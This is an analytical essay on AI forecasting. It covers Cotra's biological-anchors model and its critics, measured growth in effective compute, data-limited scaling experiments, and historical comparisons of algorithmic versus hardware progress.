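
Kokotajlo drew the line at 10^35 FLOP because of Cotra's weights. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have 35% of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%, so Cotra's median is about 3 × 10^34 FLOP if the overlap between the ranges is ignored.

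### Horizon length

Epoch AI defines the effective horizon length as roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. This can be a single word for a model that predicts the next word, but it might be years of decisions for a model that runs a company. Compute rises in direct proportion to the horizon length, so a horizon of one year requires about 30 million times as much as a horizon of one second. Cotra called the horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty in the neural network estimates.

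The argument for a long horizon starts with how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar practiced StarCraft for 400,000 subjective years, while professional players need a few. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that people were unlikely to write such a learning method by hand, so it would have to emerge from training, as it did from evolution. Evolution selected animals based on how well they learned over a whole life, so comparing how well two models learn might also take months or years of experience.

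Cotra illustrated this with video games. Suppose a person takes an hour to learn a new game, and a model needs 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second to learn as fast. The formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million. So the absence of such a model in 2020 didn't show that the training method couldn't produce one.

People can also shorten the horizon by rewarding behavior that usually pays off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth, or by training a model on short steps of reasoning that it can chain together. Some long-range skills may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's system for the game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty. Its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

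The average horizon of a mixture of skills is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on the proportions. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the training data covers skills that take one second, the same fraction of what remains covers skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Nobody knew the value of q, or whether training data would divide up this way.

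### From compute to a date

The second half of the model deals with effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since the reference year, 2020. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

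Together these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, or about a trillion over 30 years. The full model adds a burst of spending before 2025 and slower growth once the limits apply, but produces a similar result. It gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

A reader can use the model to convert a disagreement about 10^35 FLOP into a difference in years. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo notes that a reader who raises Cotra's 50% chance for that amount to 80% should bring the median forward from about 2050 to about 2040. To see why, suppose the reader also multiplies the probability for every smaller amount by 1.6. The new median is then the year in which the old forecast gave a probability of 50/1.6, or about 31%. Linear interpolation between the old forecast's 8% in 2030 and 47% in 2050 puts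 that year at about 2042.

Much of the shift in the median comes from the proportional rule. If the extra probability all went to amounts just below 10^35, as someone who accepts the coin example might prefer, the median would hardly move.

### Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and nostalgebraist

Yudkowsky answered the report in 2021 with an imagined dialogue between himself and Open Philanthropy. He objected that machines and brains use resources differently, so the amount one uses is a poor guide to what the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted the arrival of AI by asking when computers would have 20 watts of power. He expected the first human-level AI to come from a method that Cotra's formula didn't describe, perhaps one that wasn't entirely a neural network. He thought the search for such methods would produce human-level AI well before 2050.

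Yudkowsky also doubted the hypothetical itself. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. If so, no amount of compute within the range would make the method work, and the calculation would have no answer.

Yudkowsky also thought the 2050 date was suspicious. He cites a half-joking rule, which he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky predicts that somebody will publish another such estimate two years before the end of the world.

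Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had taken the report for a prediction of how AI would be built. Karnofsky agreed that nobody was likely to build AI by brute force on such a scale. He used the anchors to bound the date, reasoning that once a developer can afford an extremely wasteful method, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one. On this basis he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and he put the chance of its arrival at at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He added that anyone who expected AI sooner on other grounds had no reason to move to a later date because of the anchors.

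This reply is a good answer to the objection that new methods will make the calculation irrelevant, since new methods can only bring the date forward. It doesn't answer the objection that the wasteful route might fail, because the date is a limit only if that route works. Karnofsky recognized this, and said that something close to the GPT design, with decades of improvements, would probably work. The reply also makes 2050 less informative, because a late limit is compatible with a much earlier arrival, whereas Cotra had offered the figures as a rough central estimate.

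The blogger nostalgebraist argued that most of the report's detail made little difference. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, there will eventually be enough compute for any of the anchors, even a rerun of evolution. In his view, the conclusion therefore mostly restates the assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image classifiers. Cotra had been open about this, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

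Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, put the forecasts from a tournament into Cotra's model but kept her distribution over required compute. This lowered the chance that somebody could afford the compute by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. The tournament's forecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, so their other forecasts must have been much more pessimistic than hers.

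### The growth rates after five years

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year. Alexander discusses the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

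The time to grow by twelve orders of magnitude is 12 divided by the base-ten logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

12 / log(3.6) = 21.6 years
12 / log(10.7) = 11.7 years

Growth from GPT-3 in 2020 reaches Kokotajlo's line in about 2042 at the first rate and in about 2032 at the second. The first date is earlier than Cotra's median because growth slows later in her model.

Alexander blames most of the error on Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 1.3-fold a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 3-fold. We can calculate the effect of each correction separately.

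| Inputs | Growth in physical compute | Growth from algorithms | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 22 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8-fold | 3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 12 |

Cotra's source found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could work directly on image classification, whereas nobody could yet measure progress toward such a model. Using the original rate would have shortened the 22 years only to 18, so most of the error came from the choice of task. Alexander explains that the classifier was an easy target by then, and that algorithms improve faster on hard problems, where more gains remain.

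The rate of algorithmic progress is still in dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about 3- to 4-fold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for matching the capabilities of earlier models.

When Crox reran Davidson's model, the date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to about 2030. Better growth figures alone moved it to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research and development, which lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Alexander presents the 2030 result as the effect of better growth figures, but Crox had also changed the estimate of how much compute is enough, and the new estimate rests on a percentage that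 he admitted was hard to measure.

### Whether the method deserves credit

Alexander concludes that the method was mostly sound but that one bad input spoiled the forecast. Progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed, and no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced deep learning. Alexander grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, and that nostalgebraist was right that the forecast could depend heavily on one or two weak numbers. In Alexander's view, the strange anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancel out, leaving an average near the most plausible one.

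A critic replying on the forum LessWrong in 2026 thought this conceded too much to the method. Rough estimates work when every input is off by a factor of about two, because some of the errors cancel, but they fail when one input has no connection to the thing being estimated. The critic saw the evolution anchor, which consists mostly of worms, as a sign that this had happened. He imagined an economist whose growth forecast allows for the Second Coming at the low end and generous aliens at the high end. Nobody would trust the middle of that forecast just because the extremes balanced.

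The comparison is a fair criticism of averaging, but it does less damage to the medium-horizon anchor, which doesn't use the worms and which Alexander says would give nearly the same date by itself. A weakness of that anchor is its horizon length, which was a guess spanning a factor of a thousand.

The critic also disputed the claim that there had been no new paradigm. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, so using more compute on each answer now produces ability that once required a bigger training run. Alexander regards this as a real change but too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. One commenter agreed, adding that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Yudkowsky's objection still partly applies. The reasoning models o1 and o3 score well above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, so an estimate of algorithmic progress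 based on loss alone would miss most of their improvement.

Yudkowsky remained unpersuaded. Kokotajlo recalled changing each setting in Cotra's spreadsheet to a value he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come before the numbers. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Even on Kokotajlo's account, the forecast depended mostly on the person choosing the settings. The spreadsheet did let him and Cotra see that they disagreed most about the compute required, which is why he wrote the post about twelve orders of magnitude.

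### Speed and distance

The measured growth rates show how fast developers are approaching the anchors, but not whether any anchor is in the right place. If effective compute had grown steadily from GPT-3's level in 2020, it would pass the anchors' medians in these years:

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2033 | 2027 |
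| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2051 | 2037 |

The later dates in the right-hand column are doubtful, since they assume that spending and algorithms can keep up this pace for another decade.

If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it grows about 1.5-million-fold in six years, which puts the largest training runs of 2026 at roughly 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. Only the lifetime anchor's median is below that. AI is not yet transformative. This is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra already considered unlikely, but it doesn't test the five larger anchors.

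No one has run the methods of 2020 with 5 × 10^29 FLOP. The figure assumes that those methods would have kept improving with more compute, but developers replaced them. The models of 2026 therefore don't quite refute Yudkowsky's prediction that the GPT design would level off.

An early arrival of transformative AI wouldn't show how much compute it requires either. A threshold of 10^35 FLOP with 10.7-fold growth gives a date of about 2032, and so does 10^30 FLOP with 3.6-fold growth. The corrected model's agreement with today's shorter forecasts therefore only weakly supports Cotra's estimate of the compute required.

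Faster growth in compute also makes the forecast date depend less on the threshold. At the 2.5-fold annual growth implied by Cotra's later trends, compute would increase by a factor of nearly 10,000 in the ten years between a median of 2040 and one of 2050. At 10.7-fold a year, it would increase that much in less than four years.

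## Larger transformers and the limit set by data

Cotra's formula for training compute includes the number of examples a network needs, and assumes they are available. For language models, getting enough examples is becoming harder. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, grows fourfold each year. After ten years at these rates, there would be about a million times more compute but only a third more text.

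### The scaling law when data is fixed

The scaling law that researchers most often use comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It predicts a language model's loss as

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers choose the constants E, A, B, a and b to fit the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. It is greater than zero because nobody can predict text perfectly, however much they have read. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents a and b determine how fast these extra losses shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.34, for example, doubling the number of parameters cuts A/N^a by about a fifth.

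If D stays fixed while N grows without limit, A/N^a shrinks to nothing and the loss levels off at

E + B/D^b

Extra parameters can't push the loss below this floor. The 2022 study put E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28, using natural logarithms instead of base two. For a model with GPT-3's size and GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

An infinitely large model trained on the same data would reach 1.94. A model of the original size trained on ten times as much data would reach 1.88 and would need only ten times the compute.

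The effect of a trillion times more compute therefore depends on how much data comes with it. The GPT-7 in Kokotajlo's second project has 10^17 parameters and trains on 10^17 tokens. If the formula still holds that far beyond any real training run, GPT-7's loss would be 1.70, but with GPT-3's data it would be 1.94. Kokotajlo's fairy supplies no extra text, so the project would have to find the data itself. Extrapolating from earlier scaling laws, Kokotajlo expected GPT-7's loss to be a quarter of GPT-3's. By this formula it would be only 15% lower than GPT-3's, because E is constant, although nearly all the loss above E would be gone.

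The formula treats every token as new, so it predicts the same result for a billion different tokens as for a hundred million repeated ten times. And because it adds the two penalties, it implies that a shortage of data hurts a big model exactly as much as a small one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with five model sizes and up to 400 million tokens, and found that a shortage hurts larger models more. A formula in which size and data interact fit their results much better.

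### Unlimited compute and 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues, at Stanford, wanted to know how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's data, so that they could use far more compute than usual for each token. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that much text would suit a model with 10 million parameters, but their models had between 150 million and 1.4 billion.

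The experiments began with the standard recipe, which is to make the model bigger and repeat the data. Both steps eventually made the results worse. A model with 300 million parameters improved over the first passes through the text, then got worse because it was overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training text that don't help with new text. Even with the best number of passes for each size, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The estimated best loss this recipe could reach was 3.75.

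The remedy was an old technique called weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. A parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up, so the model holds on to patterns that recur and tends to lose the accidents. Developers usually set the strength of the decay to 0.1, a value that many of them copied from GPT-3. The best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. Kim and colleagues tuned the decay, the size of each adjustment and the number of passes together for each size. Bigger models then did better again, and the losses closely followed

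loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters.

| Parameters | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 3.78 |
| 300 million | 3.60 |
| 600 million | 3.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.47 |
| Infinitely many | 3.43 |

Going from 1.4 billion parameters to infinitely many lowers the loss by 0.05/1.4^1.02, or about 0.04.

A better way to use the compute is to train several models and combine them in an ensemble. The models differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training text. To predict a token, the ensemble averages the models' scores for each candidate. With models of 300 million parameters each, the loss approaches 3.34 as more models are added, and an ensemble of three already has a lower loss than an infinitely large single model. This may be because text often contains several clues to the next word, and each model tends to learn a different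 subset of them.

Ensemble members worked best with different settings from a single model. Giving each member more passes over the data and less weight decay, so that it overfits more, lowered the limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Ensembling and retuning together lowered the limit by 0.16, about four times the gain from making the 1.4-billion-parameter model infinitely large. The estimated limit is 3.17 when both the number of members and their size go to infinity. A model with a loss of 3.75 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 43, compared with about 1 in 24 at a loss of 3.17.

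Kim and colleagues calculate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text, or about a billion tokens, to reach a loss of 3.17. Unlimited compute would therefore give the same modest benefit as about 800 million extra tokens. This estimate relies on several extrapolations, because 3.17 is the limit of a curve through four points, each of which is the limit of another curve fitted to ensembles of at most five models. The best ensemble they trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much data. Changing the random seed shifted the single-model limit of 3.43 by up to 0.02, which is half of the gain from increasing model size from 1.4 billion parameters to infinity.

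Nobody knows whether the saving would be as large for a commercial model. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves suggest that the ratio stays roughly constant as the data grows, but GPT-3 was trained on nearly 200 times as many tokens. In a more practical test, they trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Some of the improvement came from repeating the data and using smaller batches, which they didn't do for the comparison model.

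Weight decay and ensembles are both decades old, so these gains didn't need a new idea. But someone who ran the standard recipe with a trillion times more compute would have seen the model get worse, and might have concluded that the transformer had reached its limit. The answer to the thought experiment can therefore depend on whether the researchers are allowed to change a known algorithm's settings. In Kokotajlo's version they can, because they have five years.

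### Smaller batches and longer runs

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that Kim and colleagues had not reached the limit either. They had kept the batch size fixed. The batch size is the number of passages a program processes before each adjustment to the parameters. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion tokens of text, Min found that a batch of 64 passages worked better than larger or smaller ones. Developers typically use 512 to 2,048 for models this size. Reducing the batch from 512 to 64 lowered the loss from 3.12 to 2.98, probably because a small batch gives a noisier estimate of how to adjust the parameters, and the noise makes it harder for the model to memorize the text.

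With this change, the model kept improving for 20 passes through the data instead of 8. Min then cut the text into different passages on every pass and adjusted how the model stores its vocabulary, which raised the number to 32. For a model a tenth of the size, the number rose from 40 to 240.

Small batches make training slow because each adjustment has to wait for the one before. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best loss. More chips can process a larger batch in the same time, but larger batches do worse here. Chips can also share the work of a single step, which shortens the run but requires more of them. In Kokotajlo's story every computer becomes a trillion times faster, so those 20 years would pass in less than a millisecond. A real developer with a bigger budget gets more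 chips, which are much less useful for a long chain of steps than faster ones. A thought experiment about "unlimited compute" therefore needs to specify a time limit as well as an amount of data.

Other work from 2026 has found further savings, mostly small. Xu and colleagues trained models on an extra copy of each passage with some words hidden at random, which had about the same effect as using 1.3 times as much data. *q0* (2026) reduces the compute needed to train an ensemble by using snapshots from different points in a single training run as the members. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) analyzes a simplified model of repeated training, in which adding members to an ensemble at a given point in training reduces only the part of the error that varies randomly between runs. It also cites a result that, with unlimited data and under certain conditions, enlarging a single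 model works at least as well as ensembling. The large advantage Kim and colleagues found for ensembles may therefore depend on scarce data.

### Using compute in place of text

Repeating the data is the simplest substitute for new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes a 2023 finding that up to four passes were almost as good as new text, and that the benefit then fell quickly. Min's results show that better settings can raise the number of useful passes considerably. Testing the model on text it has not seen shows when it starts to overfit, so nobody has to judge its answers.

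A model can also generate its own training data. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a new model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. It reached a loss of 3.36, close to the ensemble's 3.32 and much better than the 3.57 of the best single model of that size. More surprisingly, when the text came from just one model of the same size, the new model still did better than its teacher, which had learned only from the original data. According to one theory, the student combines what the teacher learned with what it would have learned itself, and so acts like a small ensemble. This worked because the mixture still included real text, whereas earlier studies had found that training on a model's own output can make models worse.

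Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, calls synthetic data "a big mistake". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton's former student Javed says somebody has to decide which generated data is good, since a simple program could produce endless harmful text. When the interviewer suggested using the loss to decide, Javed asked who would produce the data if all the engineers went on vacation. He gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Training it on synthetic data would first require experts who understood the problem well enough to simulate it, but the drone could learn from its own flights without them.

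The Stanford experiment is a partial counterexample, since no one selected the generated text. But it only got more out of the original data. However many times a model trains on the web, it won't learn how an echo sounds in a particular room if nobody has recorded it, so Javed's objection holds for knowledge that has to come from outside the data.

Reinforcement learning gets new information by having the model attempt tasks and rewarding good results. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, why this takes so much compute. An attempt may involve hundreds of thousands of steps, but in the simplest version the model learns nothing until the attempt is finished and graded. A value function would help by estimating how well things are going during the attempt. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't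 have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks a value function only makes learning faster, and if he is right, more compute could replace it.

Finally, a model can use more compute after training, by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. How much this helps depends on how reliably a checker can recognize correct answers. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem on each try. With a perfect checker, 100 tries give a 63% chance of finding a correct answer, and 1,000 tries give more than 99.9%. But if the checker also accepts 1% of wrong answers, then out of 10,000 tries it will accept about 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones. Only about half of the accepted answers are correct, and making more tries doesn't change that proportion.

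The same checker would cause more trouble in reinforcement learning, because rewarding the wrong answers it accepts would train the model to produce more of them. Both methods therefore work best where checking is easy and reliable. A program called a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, and tests can catch many errors in software. No similar check exists for a business plan or a choice of research topic, whose results may take years to appear.

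A proof from November 2026 shows what compute can do when its output can be checked perfectly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A proof checker could confirm that the shorter version was still valid, so nobody had to trust Claude's judgment about what to leave out.

### Karpathy, Sutskever and Sutton

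In May 2024, Karpathy said he would know exactly what to do with a computer ten times bigger. In the full passage, which Willison quotes, he called better algorithms "a bonus, not a necessity", but limited the claim to the time being and added "Possibly not forever". A bigger computer still has uses, but the obvious one in 2020 was to train a larger model on more text, and that works less well once the text runs out. His claim about algorithms holds up less well, if Kaplan is right about how much they contributed to recent progress.

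Sutskever took almost the opposite view in the November 2025 interview. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could invest in bigger training runs and be confident of a better model. He said that because the data for these runs is finite and the runs are already huge, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". A hundred times more scale would, in his view, make a difference but not transform everything. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but "something important" would still be missing.

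Sutskever thinks today's models lack the ability to generalize from little experience. He compares them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while a second student does nearly as well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning. He allows that neurons might also do more computation than we think, which would make the gap harder to close.

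The experiments with scarce data support Sutskever on the size of the gap. GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and with a fivefold saving it would still need about twenty. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that models can do extraordinary work without learning as efficiently as people. It doesn't show that they generalize well, because in mathematics a machine can practice almost without limit and check every result.

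Sutskever also argued that testing new ideas takes relatively little compute. No single experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, he said, and AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom, used two. Patel objected that researchers adopted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed, but thought that his company had enough compute to prove its ideas. In July 2026 the company announced a deal with the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) to increase its compute tenfold, and Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". That fits his account, in which the idea comes before the big computer. The deal is weak evidence that the idea works, because NVIDIA was also investing in the company, which had not released any notable models or papers by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe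 Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

People often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) in favor of scaling. It argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while, but that these systems eventually lost to general methods, such as search and learning, that improve with more computation. Sutton also says that AI needs sophisticated algorithms, as long as they can use more computation, so the essay does not argue that compute alone is enough.

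Sutton doubts that language models are an example of his bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of compute, which fits the lesson, but they learn from text that people wrote, and he expects this to hold them back as the supply of text on the internet runs out. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He said that it has no goal, so nothing makes one reply better than another, and that it doesn't adjust its parameters when something unexpected happens. Sutton wants agents that act, observe the consequences and keep learning from them throughout their lives. Patel replied that human text could provide a starting point, because a model that already gets some answers right can earn rewards and learn from experience. Sutton accepted that this was possible in principle, but said that in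 practice researchers who start from human knowledge have always failed to move beyond it.

The mathematical results of 2026 support Patel on this point, since Claude began as a predictor of human text and later helped prove something no person had proved. But Sutton had already made an exception for mathematics. He said that finding a proof is a real goal and that working out the consequences of assumptions is mostly computation, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by observing it.

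The ARC-AGI-3 games are a better test of his view, because the player has to discover the rules by acting. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on them by itself, but scored far higher once Zeng and colleagues had it write down the rules as a program and correct them as it played. This is close to the kind of learning Sutton says language models can't do, and the model did it without any change to its parameters. But the games are much simpler than the world, and they can easily be reset and replayed. A model that wrote down the rules of a factory or a hospital would have far more to discover, and its experiments would take longer and could do serious damage.

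## Old algorithms on new hardware

Researchers can't run the methods of 2020 with 10^35 FLOP, but they can run the methods of 1989 on computers thousands of times faster than the ones their inventors used. If a newer method does much better on the same computer, the difference is due to the method. Researchers can also run a new method on an old machine, or on a new machine slowed down to match.

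### Digits, chess and logic

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. It had about 10,000 parameters, and training it on 7,291 images took three days on a workstation. Karpathy rebuilt it in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022) and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. The copy misread 4.1% of the test images, close to the original's 5.0%. Training the original network for longer would not have helped much, because it already misread only 0.14% of its training images.

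Karpathy then kept the same data and roughly the same network but changed the method. Later techniques, such as a better rule for adjusting the parameters and training on slightly shifted copies of the images, cut the error to 1.6%. Some of these techniques make memorizing harder and so require more passes through the data, so even this improvement took some extra compute. The 1989 method, when trained on seven times as many images, still had an error of about 3%.

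Chess programs make better use of speed, because they can always search deeper. Elo points measure playing strength, and a player 200 points ahead of an opponent can expect to score about 76%. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had versions of the chess program Belle play each other at different search depths. Each extra level added roughly 200 points, and somewhat less at greater depths. With 30 legal moves per position and the best possible pruning, each level multiplies the work by about 5.5, so a machine a thousand times faster searches about four levels deeper. An unchanged program might therefore gain up to 800 points.

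In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke tested a modern chess program with less compute. Stockfish 8 has a rating of about 3,400 on recent hardware and reached about 3,000 with the compute of a 1997 home computer. Hippke estimated that it would have matched Kasparov on a 1994 desktop, three years before IBM did so with a supercomputer. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers a longer period and attributes about half of the progress in computer chess to better hardware rather than better algorithms, though its data are very noisy.

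A SAT solver takes a logical formula with many yes-or-no variables and looks for values that make it true. Engineers use them to check chip designs. If a solver tried every combination, a machine a thousand times faster would let it handle only ten more variables, so it has to rule out large groups of combinations at once. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on twenty-year-old computers. They concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

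That conclusion depends on the choice of problems. Grace found that solvers in recent competitions had improved by 5% to 15% a year, which compounds to between 3-fold and 16-fold over two decades, far less than hardware improved in that time. Surveys that chose their problems in hindsight showed much faster progress.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same seven years. Cotra started from this measurement.

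### The LSTM and the transformer

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from published results that better methods made language-model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and have since revised their figures.

They measured compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old one, and treated it as a function of the old method's budget C:

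f(C) = C / (compute with which the new method matches the old method's result at C)

If an old network needs 10^18 FLOP to reach some loss and a new one needs 10^17, then f(10^18) is 10. Earlier work usually assumed that f was the same at every budget. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes such an innovation as shifting the curve of capability against compute to the left. One small experiment would be enough to measure a shift alone, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some innovations also make the curve steeper.

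The old network in their main comparison was the LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time and has to carry whatever it will need later in a memory of fixed size. They trained LSTMs and modern transformers of many sizes on web text and fitted a curve to the best loss that each type reached with a given amount of compute:

transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093
LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

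No model can reduce the loss below 1.9. Ten times more compute cuts the loss above 1.9 by 19% for a transformer and by 14% for an LSTM. To reach the same loss, an LSTM needs f times as much compute as a transformer, and f grows in proportion to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute budget. The transformer's advantage therefore nearly doubles each time the LSTM's budget grows tenfold.

| Point of comparison | Advantage of the transformer |
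|---|---|
| Loss of 3.4 above the floor, measured | 7.9-fold |
| Loss of 2.5 above the floor, measured | 29-fold |
| Training budgets of 2017, extrapolated | about 77-fold |

Most other improvements were small and did not grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by replacing four parts of the modern one with versions from about 2017. Its scaling curve had almost the same slope, and it needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern design. When the four changes were tested one at a time, their combined savings had appeared to be 3.55-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that swapping single parts exaggerates how much each one matters, because an old part may work worse in a new design, as a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

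The other change whose value grew with scale was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and others advised making the model about five times bigger and using about twice as much text when the compute budget grew tenfold. The 2022 study of compute-optimal training found that both should grow about threefold. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the 2022 formula rather than by training models. They assumed that developers had followed the old advice, but for many models it isn't known whether they did.

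Extended to a typical budget of 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the estimates multiply to

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, 3.7 to the new division between model size and data, and 2.6 to everything else they included. They compare the logarithms of these factors because the gains multiply. The first two multiply to about 1,300, and log 1,300 is 88% of log 3,360, the logarithm of the total gain. The transformer alone accounts for 72%. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which gave the transformer a single factor of about 7, had credited it with only 20%.

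### Small models and a long extrapolation

The transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million. GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these transformers. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. Most of the measured range lies between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP, so a budget of 10^22 FLOP is about four orders of magnitude beyond it.

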